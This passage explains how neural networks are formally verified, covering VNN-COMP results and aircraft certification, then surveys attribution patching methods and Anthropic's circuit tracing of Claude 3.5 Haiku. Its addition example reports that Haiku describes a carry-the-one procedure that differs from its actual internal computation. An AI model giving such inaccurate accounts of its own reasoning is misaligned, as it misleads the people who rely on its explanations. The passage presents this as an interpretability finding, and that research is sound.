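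Splitting the problem into cases can tighten the limits. Suppose the inputs of the two-input network can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so that s runs from −2 to 2, and a developer has to show that y never exceeds 1.2. Now h₁ also needs an upper line, (s + 2)/2, and the best choice of α gives only y ≤ 1.5. The developer can instead treat the two states of h₁ separately. If h₁ is off, y = −2h₂, which is at most 0. If h₁ is on, s lies between 0 and 2, and the earlier calculation gives y ≤ 1, so the requirement holds in both cases.

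This procedure, called branch-and-bound, splits only the cases that the bounds leave open, and splits them again if necessary. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) showed how to include the splits in fast linear bounds without a slow linear programming solver. A split adds a condition, such as "the sum entering this unit is at least 0". The method multiplies the condition by a number β and adds it to the bound. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best value without risking a false proof. Branch-and-bound gives an exact answer if it runs to the end, and its bounds are still valid if it stops early.

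### How far the proofs have scaled

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported on eight teams and 16 regular problem sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported on 13 tools and 24 regular sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

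The ACAS Xu set now has 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools decided all of them, finding that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. One of the three, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds, not counting start-up. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017.

The answers to these problems are known, so we can also measure how much accuracy the linear bounds lose on their own. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties and left the other 85 undecided. An engineer who treated every failed proof as a fault would have wrongly rejected the network in those 85 cases.

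The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Weights in each | Properties | Decided by α,β-CROWN | Time limit per property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 20 seconds |
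| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 100 seconds |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% | 480 seconds |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 20 minutes on average |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The properties of VGG-16, the largest network, allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and a small change probably leaves most units firmly on or off. The percentages also depend on how people selected the problems. For TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, they left out images for which basic CROWN bounds were already enough. All 36 decisions on the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property of those networks.

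Some developers train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers accuracy. One such network that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and proofs succeeded for 35.5%. Even with such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

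Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to bound because they multiply activations by one another and contain several kinds of non-linear function. The two networks in the competition's vision-transformer set have only two or three layers and classify small photographs with about 60% accuracy. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of their properties. The result is uncertain because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, and this set contains almost no false properties that could reveal a faulty verifier.

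Work on language models has so far produced narrower results. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that findings about a single input hold for a neighbourhood of similar inputs. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the method treats the weighted sums and the products between activations exactly and relaxes the other operations. When the neighbourhood included every small change up to a fixed size, the bounds for two of the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) were too loose to distinguish the heads. The bounds did distinguish them when the neighbourhood was fitted to actual paraphrases of a sentence.

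*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proved several properties of an altered model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers replaced one mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program, and adjusted the model under a constraint meant to stop it from bypassing that program. The proofs cover 1,280 prompts, and the researchers state that they do not verify the original GPT-2.

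All these guarantees hold only if the verifier has no bugs, and some verifiers do have them. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, as incorrect or without a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it largely with an AI coding assistant. For most problems nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers want to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

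Rounding is another weakness. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers, so their results may differ when an output is very close to the limit. Reluplex also rounded its calculations for speed. It monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this did not guarantee a correct result.

### The problem of specifying properties

The main objection to relying on such proofs is that they cover only properties that someone can write down, over inputs that someone has specified. Writing down the right property was difficult even for ACAS Xu, with its five well-understood inputs. Property 2, which looks reasonable, requires that "clear" not be the worst advice when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed for 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the mistake was in the property. The networks strongly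 favour repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn when the intruder is already distant.

The ten properties also concern only the advice. Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision, and suggested combining their method with work on the aircraft's motion.

Correct behavior is harder to specify for images because nobody has a formula for "a picture of a cat". Researchers usually start from one correctly classified picture and require that small changes to its pixels leave the classification unchanged. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that most work in the field had addressed this kind of property. Checking it would not have exposed the COVID-19 networks that relied on markers in the X-rays, since a network can use the wrong cue and still be insensitive to slight changes in brightness.

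The sentence classifiers in the competition illustrate the difficulty with language. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which becomes a point in a 30-dimensional space. The developers reword a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The property requires the classifier to give the same answer throughout the box. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has 4,000 weights, and not the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

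Researchers who seek formal guarantees can reply that even an incomplete list of properties is worth checking. Checking property 8 exposed a real flaw, and the proofs for properties 3 and 4 rule out a dangerous error across a whole region, which no number of simulated encounters could do. These researchers are also extending the range of properties they can express. The competition's new specification format, for instance, allows properties that involve several networks at once.

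Another approach is to use a second network as a model of the world. One problem set in the competition includes a generator that produces a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, one of which is the vehicle's distance. A small range of these numbers can then represent images of a vehicle at about a given distance, and the verifier checks whether the network that takes the image as input estimates the distance correctly. α,β-CROWN decided 20 of these 21 problems, with networks of up to 68 million weights. The proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so someone still has to judge how closely these resemble real camera images.

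Some proofs for control systems cover every state in a bounded space instead of a small region around one example. Three tools decided all 12 problems of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables. These proofs, too, depend on a model of how the system moves. A more modest use, proposed for the sentence classifiers, is to have a small verified network screen the inputs to a larger, unverified system.

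These replies are persuasive for a controller with a few measured inputs whose designers know what it should do. They are much weaker for a general-purpose language model, because there is no agreed formula for a harmful answer and no compact description of everything a user might type.

### Proofs as evidence for aircraft certification

In aviation, proofs about a network can form part of the case for approving a system. Katz and colleagues thought that certifying ACAS Xu required proof that a set of inputs cannot produce an erroneous alert. Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft equipment, contributed a set of problems to VNN-COMP to bring verification researchers and the industry closer together. In describing the set, the company explains that certification authorities require high-assurance design and verification for safety-critical functions. It considers checking a trained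 network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functions. In 2023 the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint report on using formal methods for this purpose.

The company's three networks estimate how long a mechanical component will last from successive sensor readings. Maintenance crews could use the estimate to schedule repairs, and pilots could see it during a flight. Some of the properties limit how the estimate may respond when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when readings shift, or to stay within an expected range under stated conditions.

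Seven tools decided all 62 properties, of which 45 held and 17 did not. The counterexamples give engineers specific inputs to examine before they retrain a network or restrict its use. The proofs can replace further testing within the ranges they cover, but approval would also require evidence that the sensors are reliable and that the ranges include the conditions the aircraft will meet.

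## Attribution patching: estimating thousands of interventions from one gradient

Nobody can write down a property to prove for most of what a language model does. Researchers can still find which parts of the network produce a particular behaviour by replacing an internal value and checking whether the output changes. This measures the effect of each replacement exactly, but a large model has billions of values to replace. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements from a single gradient.

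### Swapping one activation between two prompts

The exact experiment, activation patching, needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he began at the AI company Anthropic, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a second version in which Mary gives the bag. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of the 2019 model, continues the first prompt with "Mary" and the second with "John". The output measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". (These scores, or logits, determine the probability of each possible next token.)

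The researcher runs the first prompt and stores every activation, then runs the second prompt, overwrites one activation with its stored value, and lets the run continue. If this change moves the answer from "John" to "Mary", the activation carried the information about who gave the bag. The parts of the network that recognise English or determine that a name comes next behave the same way in both runs, so they do not affect the comparison.

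A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads and blocks of neurons called MLPs read from this stream and add their results to it. A patch can replace the whole stream at one token, the output of one head, or the activation of one neuron.

The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose either component A or component B is enough to produce a behaviour. Copying either one from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that lacks it restores the behaviour, but copying only A in the opposite direction has no effect because B still works. If the behaviour needs both components, copying only one into the run that lacks the behaviour has no effect, but copying either one in the opposite direction removes the behaviour. A component can therefore be important even when its exactly measured effect is zero.

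Each patch requires its own forward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

### One gradient for every patch

Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a first-order estimate:

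change in output measure ≈ (new activation − old activation) · gradient

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations. A backward pass on the run that would receive the patch supplies the gradient. When an activation is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results. The backward pass computes the gradient for every activation, so these three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch.

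GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each, or 1,200 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head's output separately at every token takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. For the neurons of Chinchilla, the same calculation gives a factor of nearly 700 million. Nanda admits that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first and examine only the important ones in detail.

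He compared the estimates with true patching in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were accurate for the outputs of individual heads and of most layers, but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and a linear approximation works best for small ones. The model also rescales the stream to a standard size before passing it to each component, and this rescaling is far from linear when most of the stream changes.

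### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Gradient estimates can be badly wrong, as with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 6, its value is 0.9975 and its slope is only about 0.0025. If a patch moves z from 6 to −6, the estimated change is −12 × 0.0025, or about −0.03, but the true change is −0.995. The estimate can also be too large. If z moves from 0 to 6, the estimated change is 1.5, but the true change is just under 0.5.

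For each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from that token and each earlier one. It converts the resulting scores into attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score. When the weight is close to 0 or 1, the attention is saturated and the gradient is almost zero, so attribution patching can miss an important query or key.

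AtP*, proposed by Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, and uses the gradient only from that point on. Suppose an attention weight follows the sigmoid above, and the output measure changes by 2 per unit of that weight. The ordinary estimate is −0.06, and the corrected one is −1.99. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

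The other common failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a modest error in one can then be a large error in the total. The direct effect reaches the output through the residual stream, and the indirect effect comes from changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small.

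To fix this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 1.00. For a model with 21 layers, the average is about 0.06. This is still inaccurate, but it can move the component high enough on the list for someone to test it.

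Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the misses by comparing each component's direct effect with its total effect. They highlight three of the neurons that this repair helped most. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

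### Finding the largest effects, and bounding the rest

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights in the sizes they used. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. Another pair used names as in Nanda's example, and a third was unrelated text. They also used two larger collections, one with 120 pairs of prompts about names and one where the next word should be "a" or "an".

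They counted how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest true effects, including the cost of confirming each candidate by real patching. They compared attribution patching with several slower searches:

- patching components one by one in random order
- patching random subsets and averaging the results for each component
- patching fixed blocks and then searching inside the blocks with the largest effects, with or without several levels of blocks.

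Attribution patching took less compute than all of these methods, and AtP* improved on it. For attention, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. The method still missed a small minority of the important components, since finding 90% of them was much easier than finding them all. The estimates were only somewhat less useful when the prompts were unrelated. The correction for cancellation helped less on larger collections of prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for single pairs and less compute-intensive versions for collections.

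These results concern how the method ranks components. Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimated effects were to the true ones, or how many unimportant components the method ranked highly, because real patching reveals those.

Real patching cannot reveal an important component if it is left off the list of candidates to patch. To bound the effect of such components, Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components that AtP* ranks highest and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. If effects add up, the difference estimates the component's effect. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect among the remaining components, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%.

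In one test, the limit fell fairly early to the size of the largest effect that AtP* had missed. In another, where AtP* had missed nothing large, the limit kept falling as more subsets were patched. Such a limit is more useful for a release decision than a list of important components, because it indicates how large a missed effect could be. It is weaker than the proofs for aircraft networks, though, because it covers only the chosen prompts and output measure and can fail when components interact. In the "A or B" example, patching either component alone does nothing while patching both removes the behaviour, which breaks the assumption that effects add up.

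### From components to connections

To learn how the important components work together, researchers also look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, where it becomes part of the input to every later component that reads the stream. A researcher can test a single connection, or edge, by replacing that output for just one of the later components.

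ACDC, an automated search for circuits, patches edges one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) use the gradient estimate instead. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

They compared the methods on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit. GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the right name in the first task and choose a year later than a given one in the second. In the third, a small model had to complete the documentation of a Python function. They measured how well each method's scores separated the edges in the known circuit from the rest. Edge attribution patching did best on the two GPT-2 tasks, and ACDC did best on the documentation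 task.

Syed and colleagues were comparing an approximation that had, surprisingly, beaten a search based on exact patching, so they also checked its estimates against true patching on the documentation task. The match was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as the method making effects look twice as large as they are. The slope is poor evidence for this, because a correlation this weak would produce a slope of about 0.52 even if the estimated and true effects varied equally widely. They found more convincing evidence in a few outlying edges. As they moved an activation gradually to its new value, its effect levelled off while the gradient estimate kept growing.

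So the method can recover a known circuit fairly well even when it estimates individual effects badly. The known circuits are also an imperfect standard, since people found them by hand and may have missed parts. Syed and colleagues recommend running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. On the documentation task, this combination did better than edge attribution patching alone.

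Attribution patching does not work with the output measure that ACDC's developers recommended. They used the KL divergence to measure how far the patched output differs from the original. It is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so its gradient at the starting point is zero, and attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique, which resembles Fletcher's method, divides the output among the components of each earlier layer in turn. Its rules aim to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer.

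The rules amount to treating some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass:

- Where the model rescales the residual stream, the divisor stays fixed.
- Where it multiplies two activations together, each receives half of the relevance.
- Weighted sums keep their ordinary gradient.
- The smooth activation function GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The rule holds Φ(x) fixed.

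If a patch moves the input x of a GELU from −0.75 to 2, the output changes by 2.12. The slope at −0.75 is almost exactly zero, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.002. The rule uses Φ(−0.75), about 0.23, and predicts 0.62, which is still far too low but large enough to show that the neuron has an effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true patching on 100 pairs of prompts about names, in eight models. The table shows how well each estimate correlates with true patching in four of these models, with attribution patching before the slash and relevance patching after it.

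| Patched activation | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |

Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 Small. For MLPs in GPT-2 Large, it raised the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956, but the results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are much weaker. A correlation of 0.622 means that the estimates account for only about 39% of the variation in the true effects. A smaller Qwen2 model, with half a billion weights, reached at least 0.92 for all three kinds of activation, so size or depth may be part of the problem.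 Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1.

Integrated gradients is a slower way to improve on the gradient, averaging it at several points between the old and new activations. When a sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −6, ten evenly spaced points give an estimated output change of −0.995, which is correct to three decimal places. On a grammar task in a model with 70 million weights, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found circuits about as faithful with relevance patching as with ten-point integrated gradients, using much less computation. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, about 100 of which accounted for most of the model's performance on the task.

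### Benchmark results and remaining errors

To compare such methods on equal terms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks and five models. One part of it tests how well a method locates circuits. The score depends on faithfulness, which compares the circuit's performance with that of the full model:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything disabled) / (full model − everything disabled)

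A circuit that reproduces the full model's performance has a faithfulness of 1. The benchmark computes faithfulness for circuits of several sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a method scores well if even its small circuits are faithful. The best results came from attribution methods and from methods that learn which components to switch off.

Teams have since improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, found that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradient with relevance patching in the benchmark's two best attribution methods and found that it works well on Llama 3.1 for connections between whole modules, not only for individual features. Researchers also compute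 attributions on a more interpretable stand-in for the model.

A circuit can be faithful even if the estimates for its individual parts are inaccurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with the results of true patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. They found that GIM, a gradient method designed for the benchmark's scores for connections, was less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual components in 12 of 13 comparisons.

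Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in attribution patching to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the patched neuron predicted the error very poorly, and correcting for it alone made the estimates much worse. They argue that AtP* is incomplete for this reason, but they did not include it in their comparison. AtP* also does not use the kind of local correction that failed in their test, since it recomputes the attention weights exactly.

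Their own correction adds the second-order term of the approximation, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −6, this changes the estimate from −0.03 to only −0.21. Splitting the move into five steps and recomputing both terms at each step gives −0.991. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

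| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The errors are large on factual recall, and the correction barely reduces them. For Pythia-410M, a single step makes the estimates worse because the patch is too large for the approximation.

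Zhang and Wang also flag unreliable results by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. The sigmoid example scores about 6, far above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its score of 1.32 was above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

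By their count, the corrected estimate takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, whereas actually patching the head takes one forward pass. For a short list of flagged heads, real patching therefore seems to need less computation and to be more accurate. Zhang and Wang describe a newer method, Guided-AP, which measures a few effects exactly by real patching, learns the systematic errors in the estimates and corrects the remaining ones accordingly.

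### Candidates for real patching

Nanda presented attribution patching from the start as a way to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. He suggests taking the components with the highest scores and checking them with real activation patching or stricter tests. A false alarm does little harm because the check exposes it, but a missed component may never be checked. All the later work on saturation, cancellation and curvature is meant to reduce such misses. However, none of these studies compared the estimates with exact patching in a model with more than 12 billion weights, about a sixth as many as Chinchilla has.

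Exact patching also has limits. In GPT-2 Small, disabling one of the heads that copy the name into the answer causes later "backup" heads to change their behaviour and partly take over, so the measured effect understates the disabled head's normal role. Nanda points out that attribution patching may flag a backup head even where exact patching shows almost no net effect, so the cruder method can be more informative in this case.

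Before a model is released, attribution patching is most useful when testers have already found a fault. They can write one prompt that triggers the fault and a similar one that does not, use the gradient to pick out a few hundred candidate components, and then actually patch those. The results can guide a repair. But testers cannot write such a pair of prompts for a fault nobody has noticed, so the method cannot show that a model is free of faults.

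Findings from one set of prompts may not carry over to others either. Nanda describes a head in a four-layer model that helps continue repeated text in one part of a circuit and only passes on information about the previous token in another. On a narrower set of prompts, it could easily have shown just one of these behaviours. It did badly when researchers tested it on repeated random tokens.

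## Claude 3.5 Haiku: analysing a simpler stand-in for the model

Attribution patching can produce a list of the heads and neurons that affect an answer, but someone still has to work out what each of them represents. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method meant to make this easier. They train a second network to imitate parts of a language model using units that people can interpret more easily, and then analyse this replacement model instead of the original. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

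The method doesn't need a second prompt for comparison, and it can show the steps between a question and its answer. But an explanation can be correct for the replacement model and wrong for Haiku.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

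Suppose a layer holds only two numbers and represents three concepts as directions:

Texas = (1, 0)
basketball = (−0.5, 0.87)
rhyme = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three concepts change the first number, so no single label fits it. The three directions are still easy to tell apart when only one concept is active.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature activations a, and its decoder uses them to compute x̂, a reconstruction of x:

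a = ReLU(Ex + b)
x̂ = Da + c

Training adjusts the weights E and D and the biases b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few features at a time, and λ sets its strength.

The example can use one feature per concept, with the concept's direction as both its encoder and decoder weights and no biases. For Texas alone, the feature activations are 1, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. For Texas and basketball together, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the activations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the correct size. Directions interfere less in a real layer, which has thousands of numbers, but some error remains.

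The penalty also distorts the features. For Texas alone, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. A subtler problem, called feature absorption, arises when one concept includes another. If the autoencoder has a feature for New York and one for American cities, it can lower the penalty by activating only the first when the text mentions New York. The second feature then stands for American cities except New York.

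Researchers label the autoencoder's features by reading the passages that activate each one, and they make mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check their labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From ordinary text, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but they found that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. For most concepts, no such complete check exists.

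### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not the computation that produces the next ones. A transcoder is a similar network that reads the input to an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

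a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))
ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. This penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it tends to shrink strong activations less than the simple penalty above.

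The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, an average of 235 of which are active on each token. It was trained on about 16 billion tokens of text. To give a sense of the computation involved, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, would take 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 3,800 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Running Gemma 2 9B on about 380 billion tokens would take the same amount of computation. Researchers train a transcoder once and can then use it on any number of prompts.

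Letting features write to several layers makes explanations shorter. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

### From one prompt to a graph

The transcoder's errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add these differences back as constants called error terms. They also fix the attention weights, and the divisors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from that run.

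The corrected version, the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. Feature s contributes

aₛ · w(s→t)

to feature t, where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up all the routes between the two features through the residual stream and the fixed attention. Unlike the estimates in attribution patching, these contributions add up exactly to each feature's input, so the error comes from the differences between the local replacement model and the original.

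The nodes of the attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens, and its edges are the contributions between them. One backward pass from a feature computes all the contributions to it, so the complete graph takes about one backward pass per active feature, or roughly 2,350 passes for a ten-token prompt with Haiku's average number of active features per token.

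Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each contribution and rescale the contributions to each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply and add along the routes to the output, as Fletcher did for his letter maps. If A is the matrix of rescaled contributions, the total influence of every node on every other is

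A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, the pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The researchers label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". Haiku might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have used a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

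In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group then promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

To test whether Haiku itself uses the intermediate step, the researchers changed the features' contributions inside the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

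They then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. They made similar swaps with other places, and had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not an American state.

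Some of the other confirmations are weaker than they look. The intervention holds the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect the graph predicts before that layer is certain to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is because their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They also kept the attention weights fixed during these tests, and typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The experiments can therefore show that a group of features matters, but they don't confirm how much it normally contributes.

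The method can also show that a model uses a different rule from the one it describes. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. In fact, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ended in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing those for the 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

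### How much the replacement model misses

Without the corrections for individual prompts, the replacement model is a rough imitation. In a test on a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

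Error terms make the corrected version match, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. Suppose 80% of the influence on an answer comes from one feature and 20% from an error term, and that 75% of the feature's own input comes from the prompt and 25% from another error term. Then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this share the replacement score. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from features or tokens. For one sentence about telephone interviews, the research model's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

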